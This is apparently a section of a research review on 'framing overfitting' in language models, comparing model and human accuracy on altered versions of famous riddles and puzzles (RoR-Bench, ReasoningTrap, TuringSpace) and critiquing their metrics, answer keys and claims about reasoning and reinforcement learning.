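They may also involve a slightly different error. The locomotive question resembles an old riddle, but it also looks like an exam question, and exam questions nearly always have answers. A model could get it wrong by recalling the riddle or by assuming that every question has a solution. RoR-Bench doesn't pair unsolvable problems based on famous puzzles with unsolvable problems based on unfamiliar ones, which would help to distinguish the two causes.

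### The same riddles given to people

The scores so far come only from models. To see whether people would do any better, Fascendini and colleagues gave their thirty pairs of riddles to 100 adults as well as to the nine models. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles on paper in a quiet room at Princeton University, with no time limit. About ten people answered each version of each riddle. Each model answered every version ten times, for 5,400 model responses in total.

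Some of the pairs don't rely on tricks about names. In one original, the question is which is largest, a circle, a square or a triangle, and the answer is "triangle" because it has the most letters. The choices in the altered version are a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. Another original is "What lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water?", and the answer is fire. In the altered version, water makes it thrive, so the answer is a plant.

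The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%).

Fascendini and colleagues also classified the reasoning behind each answer as either "literal" or "inventive" (relying on a trick or a non-literal reading). They found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles were inventive, while 57.6% of people's errors on the originals were literal. Because these two figures come from different riddles, it is more useful to compare how often each group looked for a trick in the altered versions. Models looked for one in 49.7% of their responses and people in 11.6%.

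One model is very different from the others, which the averages don't show. The last column below comes from a memorisation test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Originals completed almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
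| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both the original and the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the altered versions. The three models that had memorised the least (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3) had the best scores on the altered versions after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

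The link with memory also holds for individual riddles. Fascendini and colleagues scored how closely each model's continuation matched the real text. A match one standard deviation closer was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version, after adjusting for models' overall ability and riddles' difficulty. Remembering a riddle therefore seems to have helped models solve the original but made them worse at the altered version, as framing overfitting predicts.

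But models that have memorized a riddle don't always make this error. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, so it had apparently memorized the famous answers but didn't use them where they didn't apply. It isn't clear why the two models differed.

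### Whether any of the models were reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have reasoned before it answered. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model had extended reasoning turned on, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5, whose reasoning mode kept running past a time limit. They ran the other eight models on default settings, and some models reason by default.

Their statement is most doubtful for the two Gemini models. Malek and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro among the "thinking" models, and a model that reasons by default does so unless the user prevents it. Fascendini and colleagues don't report checking whether the Gemini models generated hidden reasoning. Even if both models did, hidden reasoning wouldn't fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had the same advantage and got only 47.0% of the altered riddles right.

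If the statement is correct, the study shows that language models overfit to riddles when they answer straight away. This is useful because people often use models this way, but it is little evidence about reasoning models. The comparison with people would also be uneven, because people could think for as long as they liked, while the prompt asked models for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reconsider. To learn how reasoning affects the error, researchers have to run the same model with and without reasoning on the same altered problems, as Jang and colleagues did with a set called ReasoningTrap.

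The models and the people also differed in how well they knew the original riddles. The models had seen many of them in training. Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from people who already knew a riddle, which removed 8 of 600, and most of the remaining responses apparently came from people new to the riddle. A person who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy's horse has no famous answer to fall back on. People's better performance on altered riddles could therefore come from more flexible reasoning, as Fascendini and colleagues suggest, or from not knowing the originals.

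In Luchins's water-jar experiments, practice with one method made people miss a shorter one. In the riddle study, the models are like his trained subjects, and most of the people are like his untrained control group. A fairer test would be to teach people the thirty original riddles, wait a week, and then give them the altered versions mixed in with other riddles. If they still scored around 80%, the claim about flexible reasoning would be much more convincing.

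### Everyday situations in which people fail too

People also jump to conclusions when they recognize a familiar pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday events and asked them to choose between two endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone chooses "warmer". If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, it should get colder, but people and models tended to get this wrong.

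This is effectively a matched pair. The familiar version is a sequence of events rather than a riddle. For example, turning on a stove usually heats the food.

People got 71% of the questions right overall. In a follow-up, a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again and wrote justifications for them, so inattention doesn't fully explain the result. Details that shouldn't matter had large effects. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

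Many of the questions that were hard for people were also hard for models. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and compared people's accuracy in each group with how strongly a model favoured the right answer. The correlation was 0.89 for gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open-weight model that got only 61% of the questions right. Stronger models resembled people less because they avoided many of the errors people made. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average.

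Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the errors inside the models by examining *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the text mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to structure, such as whether the object was north or south of someone. When the researchers switched off the content heads in gemma-4-12b, its answers became much less like people's. Switching off the same number of structure heads had less effect than this, and less than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence about why the model made human-like errors, but it can't show that people make them for the same reason.

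The paper's numbers are inconsistent in a few places. The methods section mentions 25 models rather than 46, and 49 people in the follow-up group rather than 70. This doesn't affect the main pattern, but the smaller details deserve some caution.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people reason from a problem's content, while Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people rely heavily on pattern matching. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the results are compatible, because in each study the errors appear where the solver has a strong expectation and the altered detail goes against it. People have watched food heat up on stoves all their lives, but most had apparently never heard the riddles. The models had learned both kinds of pattern, at least from text.

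The broader claims are harder to reconcile. If people generally reasoned from content, nearly all of them should have noticed that the stew was on the table, so Fascendini and colleagues' result probably applies to unfamiliar riddles rather than to human reasoning as a whole. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 34.6% on the altered riddles is still poor despite Studdiford and Lupyan's results, because people had no trouble with most of those riddles.

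### Ambiguous wording and apparent typing errors

Defenders of the models often argue that the altered puzzles are unfair. Some say the altered text is ambiguous, so the "wrong" answer is acceptable. Others say a near-copy of a famous puzzle probably contains a typing error, and a helpful assistant should answer what the user meant.

Some of the problems are ambiguous. In the English translation of RoR-Bench's example, two cars "travel in the opposite directions" and the solver must find when they will meet. Two cars driving towards each other are also travelling in opposite directions, so 2.3 hours is a reasonable answer. The Chinese original makes it clear that the cars are driving apart. o1 failed the problem in both languages, but only its answer to the Chinese version is good evidence of overfitting.

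The riddles have this problem too. In one altered version, a boat is filled with people, there is more than a single person on board, and the solver is asked how this is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people. Asking how something is possible suggests that it is puzzling, so a solver has some reason to look for a trick.

Fascendini and colleagues handled this better than most. They had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but found that other answers sometimes made sense, so they also scored everything with a more generous key. Under that key, the horse is an acceptable answer to the altered cowboy riddle, as long as the cowboy rides out on Monday on a horse named after the day he arrived. The pattern was the same under both keys. Under the generous key, 49.7% of the models' responses to altered riddles were inventive, and about one response in twenty was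 both inventive and correct. The great majority of the models' tricks didn't fit the text even on a lenient reading.

People read exactly the same words and were right 80.5% of the time, so ambiguity can't account for most of the models' errors unless it affects models much more than people. It might do so to some extent, since someone who knows the famous version can interpret the puzzle in a second way. But in that case the familiar form would still have influenced the answer.

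The typing-error objection is more serious, because correcting a user's slip is often the right thing to do. How likely a slip is depends on the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 1,000 people who enter the chameleon puzzle type 15 instead of 13 by accident, and 1 in 1,000 do so on purpose. A model that assumed a slip would be right for five out of six users who typed 15. But nobody types by accident that the five people on the trolley track are dead. If models were sensibly correcting errors, they should fail much more often on changes that look like slips than on changes that don't. None of the studies reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of change, though it should be possible to calculate it from their data.

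Yan and colleagues tested the objection in another way, by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered text problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, and DeepSeek R1's from 22.7% to 26.3%, so some of the errors may have been attempts to correct the user. But both models still scored far below their 86% on the original problems, so this explains only a small part of the drop.

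If a question looks like a misquoted version of a famous puzzle, the model can answer it as written and add that the famous version has a different answer. This helps both users who made a mistake and users who changed the puzzle on purpose. In the Linda problem, o1 mentioned the "classic form" of the question and then answered that form, without mentioning that the question it had been given was different. A user who had changed the puzzle on purpose would have received a wrong answer and no warning.

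### Results on newer models

The riddle study appears to include the most recent models with published matched-pair scores, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models in Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench are at least a year older. Models released since the middle of 2026 seem to have no published scores on any of the three sets.

Newer models have been tested more regularly on SimpleBench, a public test of basic questions that people tend to answer better than language models. Its human baseline is 83.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, compared with 62.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.6% for GPT-5 Pro. The human baseline comes from only nine people, so the seven-point gap between it and the best model may mean very little. The November scores are also almost a year old, so they don't show whether current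 models still trail people.

Even an up-to-date leaderboard would be only indirect evidence about framing overfitting, because SimpleBench gives each model one overall score, not separate scores for a familiar problem and an altered copy. A model's score might improve because the model is less influenced by a question's form, or because it reasons better in general.

Rerunning the older sets on new models may be a poor test, because the Misguided Attention prompts have been public since May 2024 and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model that has often seen the trolley problem with five dead people in training may have learned it as another familiar puzzle. Researchers could check for this by altering the puzzle again, for example by making the person on the other track dead too, and by testing the original alongside it. A model that assumes the five people are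 dead in the original is still answering a familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

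## Comparing answers with and without extended reasoning

Models make framing errors on the altered puzzles with and without extended reasoning, but these results don't establish whether reasoning makes the errors more likely. o1 did much better than GPT-4o on the trivial Unpuzzles, but the two models differ in more than their reasoning. In May 2025, Jang and colleagues released ReasoningTrap, a set of altered problems on which reasoning models usually did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

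### The problems and the pairs of models

ReasoningTrap has 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. The maths problems come from two sets of competition problems, 34 from AIME and 50 from MATH500. The puzzles build on ten familiar concepts, including the Fibonacci rabbits and Hilbert's hotel. Hilbert's hotel is full but has infinitely many rooms, so the manager can fit in a new guest by moving everyone along one room. In the altered version, a car arrives at an infinite garage that is only partly full, so the attendant can just use an empty space.

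To make the maths problems, Jang and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and o3-mini, to propose unusual conditions and then to solve and check the results. Each alteration had to change more than a number. In one original problem, two runners race six times, and the task is to find the probability that one of them wins exactly five. In a proposed alteration, they race once and the result is already known, so the probability is 1. Experts then curated the set.

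Four of the seven pairs are the cleanest comparisons because each is the same model with its reasoning mode off and on: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 differ from their partners, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek V3, in their training. ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini are the loosest match, since o3-mini isn't ChatGPT-4o with reasoning switched on.

Every model answered each question 16 times, and every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The non-reasoning models therefore wrote out some steps too, so the experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning more than it compares reasoning with no reasoning.

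### Measuring contamination and rigidity

The *contamination ratio* measures how much of a trace follows the original problem. Jang and colleagues split the trace into paragraphs and turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. If a trace has n paragraphs, then

contamination ratio = (number of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the correct one) / n

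Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs about the infertile rabbits. A paragraph stating that the pair can't breed might have a similarity of 0.8 to the correct solution and 0.6 to the Fibonacci solution, so it doesn't count as contaminated. A paragraph that adds 5 and 8 to get 13 pairs might score 0.5 and 0.8, so it counts as contaminated. If six of the ten paragraphs are like that one, the contamination ratio is 60%.

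The other measure, *p-pass@1*, is meant to leave out runs in which the model simply missed the changed condition:

p-pass@1 = (runs that took in the condition and gave the right answer) / (runs that took in the condition)

gpt-4o-mini checked whether each run's output reflected the condition by comparing the first 15 paragraphs with the question and the correct solution. A run passed if any of those paragraphs contained a step similar to one in the correct solution.

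In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model answers the rabbit question 16 times. It identifies the infertility condition in 15 runs and gets 6 of those right, for a p-pass@1 of 6/15, or 40%. A non-reasoning model identifies the condition in only 8 of its 16 runs and also gets 6 of those right, for a p-pass@1 of 6/8, or 75%. If neither model gets any other run right, both have an overall accuracy of 6/16, or 37.5%. A user would do equally well with either model, but p-pass@1 makes the second look almost twice as good.

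### Results on the altered problems

These are the results on the 80 puzzles. Each cell gives the non-reasoning score first.

| Puzzles (%) | p-pass@1 | Plain accuracy | Runs that took in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 | 73.0 → 97.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 | 84.2 → 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 | 86.2 → 97.4 |
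| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.5 | 80.0 → 97.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 63.6 → 59.3 | 58.6 → 39.2 | 89.1 → 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 | 89.3 → 79.7 |

The two Qwen3 models give the strongest evidence that reasoning can do harm. With reasoning on, they incorporated the condition more often, but their plain accuracy fell by about 30 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by about 20 points.

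The other pairs are less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, perhaps because it does little extra reasoning on questions this simple. DeepSeek R1's plain accuracy was only about 3 points below V3's. QwQ-32B scored slightly lower than its counterpart on p-pass@1 but 8 points higher on plain accuracy, because it missed the changed condition much less often.

Jang and colleagues also tested o4-mini, which got only 29.5% of the puzzles right. This may be weak evidence against reasoning, because the model may have been run at its "low" reasoning setting. Its scores on the maths problems in the main comparison are identical to those they report elsewhere for that setting. Moving from "low" to "high" raised its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

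On the maths problems, the reasoning model had lower plain accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons (seven pairs on each of the two sets) and tied in the other. The largest drop was again in a Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, which fell from 53.5% to 23.3% on MATH500. Many of the other gaps are small, and with only 34 AIME problems, each AIME score has an uncertainty of about 5 to 8 points. The puzzle scores are also less certain than scores from 80 independent questions would be, because the questions share ten concepts, and a model that keeps applying Hilbert's hotel, for example, may fail several of them for the same reason.

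*When Thinking Fails* extends the comparison beyond maths and puzzles. Across more than 20 models, step-by-step reasoning consistently lowered scores on two tests of following instructions. Sometimes the models neglected simple constraints or added unnecessary content. This makes it more plausible that reasoning can distract a model from the request in a prompt. But the result is only loosely related to framing overfitting, because an instruction about formatting has no famous version with a different answer.

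### Errors in the answer key

Jang and colleagues print six sample maths problems with their solutions, and three of the six have faulty answers. One of the three asks for all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. Multiplying out gives x² − 2x − 3 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −1. The answer key lists both, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.

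Another problem uses each of the integers from 1 to 9 once, as the letters a to i, with a to f being consecutive integers. The task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key uses 2 to 7 for the consecutive integers and gets 1/36. Using 1 to 6 instead gives a smaller value:

(2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

The third problem is to find the least possible value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1, but the answer key uses b = 1.

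These mistakes could favour the non-reasoning models. Maths scoring required an exact match, so a model that solved the quadratic and stopped would get credit, while one that checked its roots and rejected −1 would not. Six samples are too few to show how common such mistakes are in the whole set, but they are a good reason to distrust small differences on the maths problems.

The puzzles need little or no calculation, so this problem probably affects them less. In one puzzle, though, the position of a secret scroll is known, and the task is to give the fewest inspections needed to find it. The listed answer is one, but a solver who already knows where the scroll is could reasonably answer zero.

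Anyone reusing ReasoningTrap should check the answers first. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a filtered version with 52 of the maths problems and 33 of the puzzles.

### Counting only the runs that took in the condition

The p-pass@1 measure sensibly excludes runs in which the model misread the condition, because misreading isn't rigidity. But this leaves different selections of runs to compare. On the puzzles, the measure includes 98% of QwQ-32B's runs and only 73% of Qwen2.5-32B's. If Qwen2.5-32B tended to misread the condition on harder puzzles, its p-pass@1 comes from an easier mix of questions.

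The 15-paragraph rule may add to this. A non-reasoning model's whole response, including the answer, can fit into 15 paragraphs. The judge checked for steps from the correct solution, so it would be more likely to pass a response that had already reached the right answer. For a reasoning model that writes hundreds of paragraphs, the rule covers only the opening. The measure could therefore select correct runs more strongly for the non-reasoning model, which would raise its p-pass@1.

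The judge also seems to have failed some runs in which the model did take in the condition. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, 84.2% of runs passed the check and 74.3% of those were right, so 62.6% of all runs both passed and were right. Overall accuracy was 67.7%, so another 5.1% of runs were right even though the judge had decided that the model missed the condition. These make up about a third of the runs that failed the check, which is a high proportion to get right by luck if the judge was correct.

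Plain accuracy avoids all of these problems, though it doesn't distinguish misreading from rigidity. The large drops in the Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in both measures, so they don't depend on how the judge selected runs.

### Patterns in the traces

Jang and colleagues found that contamination had little effect on p-pass@1 until it made up about 40% of the trace. Above that level, p-pass@1 fell sharply. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, contamination also increased as the trace went on.

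They describe three patterns behind the errors. In *interpretation overload*, the model generates several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them, as in the trace that changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile". In *input distrust*, the model treats the condition as a typing or translation error and ignores it. In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

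Jang and colleagues tried ruling out typing errors in a hint, but the models continued to show similar behaviour.

The contamination ratio is a rough way to find these patterns. The original puzzle's solution and the altered puzzle's correct solution share most of their vocabulary, so a small difference in similarity may mean very little. A paragraph explaining that the Fibonacci sequence doesn't apply because the rabbits can't breed might count as contaminated just for mentioning the sequence. The ratio also weights a passing thought the same as the paragraph that settles the answer.

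Reading the traces by hand is slower but avoids some of this. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of altered puzzles, split 50 reasoning chains from five open-weight models into sentences and identified the premises and conclusion of each step. A reader can tell whether a model mentions the original solution to use it or to reject it. But 50 chains, ten per model, are too few to measure how common each kind of error is.

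The 40% threshold doesn't show that contamination causes wrong answers. A model that answers the rabbit question with a Fibonacci number has usually calculated the Fibonacci sequence, and the paragraphs with that calculation resemble the original solution. High contamination may therefore just accompany a wrong answer, whatever caused the error.

To test whether a paragraph of reasoning causes an error, researchers could insert it into a trace that was going well and see whether the final answer changes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers four kinds of unhelpful thought, including one that would suit this test because it replaces the question with a slightly different one. For the rabbits, the inserted thought might be "So we need the number of pairs after a year of breeding." If the model then usually answered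 with a Fibonacci number, the paragraph would be at least one cause of the error.

### Whether traces are reliable evidence

All of this assumes that researchers can see the trace. OpenAI hid the traces of o3-mini and o4-mini, so a judge looking for signs that these models had noticed a condition could use only the visible answer. This may explain why only 62.5% of o3-mini's puzzle runs passed the check, compared with more than 96% for each of the open-weight reasoning models.

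The problem continued with later models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit the paragraph most relevant here, in which the model considered and rejected the correct reading.

Even a complete trace can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens even on realistic prompts with no bias planted in them. A model might settle on the Fibonacci answer as soon as it recognises the rabbits, and then write "perhaps the infertility is temporary" to justify it. The reasoning would appear to have led to the error, although the model wrote it after deciding on the answer.

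*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses the word "rigidity" differently, for reasoning that has no effect on the answer. In one medical example, Claude Opus wrote two steps and GPT-5.4 wrote five before giving the correct diagnosis, and removing any step did not change the answer. However, the models may still have used those steps, because a capable model may fill the gap when a step is removed. The explanations were also short and the inference was easy, so the example may be weak evidence about traces with thousands of tokens.

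Lee, Kim and Lee instead looked for sudden large changes, or spikes, in a model's *hidden state*, the set of internal numbers from which it produces the next token. The hidden state changes with each new token the model writes. They examined 151 spikes by hand. About 73% occurred at ordinary transitions, such as the start of a calculation, and 27% came with hesitation or repeated self-correction, so a spike alone doesn't identify an error. To interpret a spike, their method checks whether the hidden state has sharply reversed direction and whether it has returned to a state from an earlier reversal. This doesn't require reading the trace, but it works only on models whose internal states researchers can access.

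The final answers show that switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its accuracy on the puzzles, whether or not its reasoning traces accurately explain why.

### Early beliefs in TuringSpace

The models in *ReasoningTrap* all date from 2025 or earlier. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) provides a much more recent analysis of reasoning traces, though the task is quite different. It has 125 interactive visual puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from bots. The model sees a screenshot, clicks or drags something, sees the result and continues. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

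Ding and colleagues studied the reasoning in all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B) on one version of each puzzle. For each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the wrong belief that decided the outcome and traced what happened to it. One author checked 50 of the attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels.

In 68% of the failures, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models often questioned it later, but seldom gave it up:

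| What the model did with its wrong belief | Share of 293 failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Questioned it at least once | 89.4% |
| Worked out the correct solution at some point | 19.8% |
| Had given up the wrong belief by the end | 7.5% |
| Ended with the correct belief | 6.5% |

In 36 of the 58 attempts in the second row, the model went back to its original mistake. On one puzzle, the model calculated where a falling block would land and stated the right cell, but then submitted the cell it had chosen first.

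In 74% of the failures, the model also justified its belief with a detail that the screenshot didn't show. In 66%, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work, which Ding and colleagues call "hallucinated prior experience".

This second behaviour is the closest to framing overfitting. In one puzzle, the task is to select the three toys directly behind a red cylinder. A purple ball sits on top of the cylinder. Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning included this possibility and the fact that leaving out the ball would give exactly three toys. But it concluded that puzzles of this type never stack toys, so it selected the ball and got the answer wrong. As with the rabbits, the model dismissed evidence in the puzzle because of an assumption about puzzles of that type.

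### How much the failed attempts can show

Ding and colleagues conclude that reasoning rarely corrects a wrong belief. But they studied only failed attempts, which excludes most cases where the model corrected its mistake in time, because those attempts would usually have succeeded. This selection partly explains the low correction rate.

The three models made 375 attempts at this version of the puzzles and succeeded in 82. If every success had begun with a wrong belief that the model later corrected, adding the 19 corrections among the failures would give 101 corrections, or 27% of attempts. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the successes were presumably right from the start. Correction was therefore uncommon in these models, but perhaps not as rare as 6.5%.

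Fabricated observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter, but this increase doesn't show that the reasoning got worse as it went on. An attempt counted if it contained even one fabrication, so longer attempts had more chances to count. If a model had a 10% chance of fabricating something in each passage, it would do so at least once in 41% of attempts with five passages and 88% of those with twenty.

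When Ding and colleagues directly varied the amount of reasoning, models usually succeeded more often with more of it. Between the lowest and highest settings, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose by 16 points to 83.2%, GPT-6 Sol's by 24 points to 52.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by almost 45 points to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's hardly changed. The study did not analyse reasoning traces from any of these four models, so the three that improved may not defend wrong beliefs in the way the analysed models did.

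Much of TuringSpace doesn't apply to text. Most failures of the three strongest models came from misreading the screen, whereas the rabbit puzzle is given to the model in full in the prompt. The order of events can also differ, since in reasoning rigidity the model takes in the condition before overriding it, while most of the wrong beliefs in TuringSpace were there almost from the start. The 36 attempts in which a model found the right solution and then abandoned it are the better comparison, but they make up only about 12% of the failures.

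The tendency to settle on an answer early also appears in text. According to *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Shojaee and colleagues saw early fixation on wrong hypotheses in 2025 in four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The dataset in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has 3,661 text-only traces, labeled with where the model became trapped and how likely it was to escape. Neither result is specifically about familiar puzzles, so they support the part about persistence but not the part about framing.

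Some evidence also suggests that longer reasoning can keep a model more open to alternatives. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) compares short and long reasoning in Qwen3-8B on tasks with several solutions. With long reasoning, the model was less overconfident and its attention spread more widely in the middle layers, where the paper locates the core of the reasoning. This effect may depend on the task, because considering alternatives helps with a problem that has many solutions, while returning to one particular alternative causes errors on an altered puzzle.

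### Training as a suspected cause

Developers train many reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. For maths, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. This could encourage framing overfitting, because if every training problem that looks like the Fibonacci rabbit problem really is that problem, a model never loses reward for assuming so.

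In a heading on their project page, Jang and colleagues state that various reinforcement learning objectives "worsen reasoning rigidity". In the paper, they write only that current methods may make it worse, and acknowledge that they haven't identified which part of the training is responsible.

Their evidence comes from comparing Qwen2.5-7B with models that other researchers had trained further. These are the scores for four of them on the altered maths problems:

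| Altered maths problems (%) | AIME, p-pass@1 | AIME, plain | MATH500, p-pass@1 | MATH500, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 38.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 47.5 | 43.0 | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 49.9 | 33.5 | 37.3 | 22.6 |
| RM-R1 | 54.8 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Eurus-PRIME | 59.2 | 40.4 | 57.3 | 42.4 |

Most of the scores fell, but not all. Eurus-PRIME did slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 by both measures, and Open-Reasoner-Zero did better on plain accuracy. More exceptions appear at other sizes, including two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters that got 33.8% and 37.5% of the altered AIME problems right, compared with 24.6% for the model they were paired with. The project page's statement that models trained with different objectives "all suffer" from rigidity is therefore too strong.

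The comparison also changes several things at once. The Qwen2.5 models had undergone *instruction tuning*, or training to follow users' requests. Further training on maths might weaken that ability even without reinforcement learning, simply because the new training doesn't exercise it. RM-R1 is an even less suitable example, because its developers trained it to judge other models' responses. The problems with the answer key apply here too.

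Reinforcement learning for reasoning can't be the only cause of this overfitting, because GPT-4o writes no extended trace and still had one of the largest drops on Unpuzzles. A model can learn to associate a famous puzzle with its answer from ordinary text, and later training may then strengthen that association.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, describe one way in which reinforcement learning could narrow a model's behaviour. Some common methods, such as GRPO, sample a group of responses to the same problem and compare each response's reward with the group's average. In its usual form, the learning signal for response i is

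advantage of i = (reward of i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gets 4 of 8 responses right has rewards with an average and standard deviation of 0.5. Each right response then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the model learns to favour the right ones. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Liang and colleagues argue that training on problems a model has already mastered therefore drives it towards *mode collapse*, where its solutions become nearly identical. A model with only one way of solving rabbit problems would be badly prepared for a version in which the rabbits are infertile, though this study concerns ordinary maths training and not altered puzzles.

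The training data may matter as much as the method. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines *distilled* models, which learn by imitating another model's written reasoning. Some learned from a mixture of DeepSeek V3's direct solutions and R1's longer ones, which often go back and check earlier steps. The distilled models' choice of approach was related to irrelevant words in the problem rather than to its structure. This resembles framing overfitting, but the wording influenced how the models reasoned and not necessarily which question they answered.

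The same work shows why reducing reasoning wouldn't always help. On factual questions, the models reasoned too long and did better when the researchers made them start with a word such as "To", which led to a shorter, more direct response. On arithmetic with counterfactual rules, they reasoned too little, and starting with "Okay" led them to check their work and improved performance by up to 60%. Counterfactual arithmetic also combines a familiar form with an unfamiliar condition, so this improvement is a counterexample to the idea that longer reasoning pulls models back to the usual solution.

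Researchers could separate these causes by training three copies of one model on the same number of problems. The first copy would learn by reinforcement on ordinary problems, the second by imitating written solutions to those problems, and the third by reinforcement on a mixture of ordinary and altered problems. If rigidity increased only in the first copy, the likely cause would be the combination of reinforcement learning and ordinary problems. If it increased equally in the first two, the problems would be a more likely cause than reinforcement learning.

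## One short question asked many times

A model that fails half of a set of altered puzzles may fail the same half every time or a different half on each run. Researchers have to ask each question repeatedly to find out which. The best-known question tested this way is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. The person who posted it tried the question on four leading models, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

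The question's form is as familiar as that of a famous puzzle, though it isn't an altered copy of one. People often ask whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby, and at 50 metres the usual answer is to walk. A model that gives this answer has treated the trip as an ordinary errand and missed that the car has to come along, which makes this an everyday example of overfitting to framing.

### Fifty-three models, ten runs each

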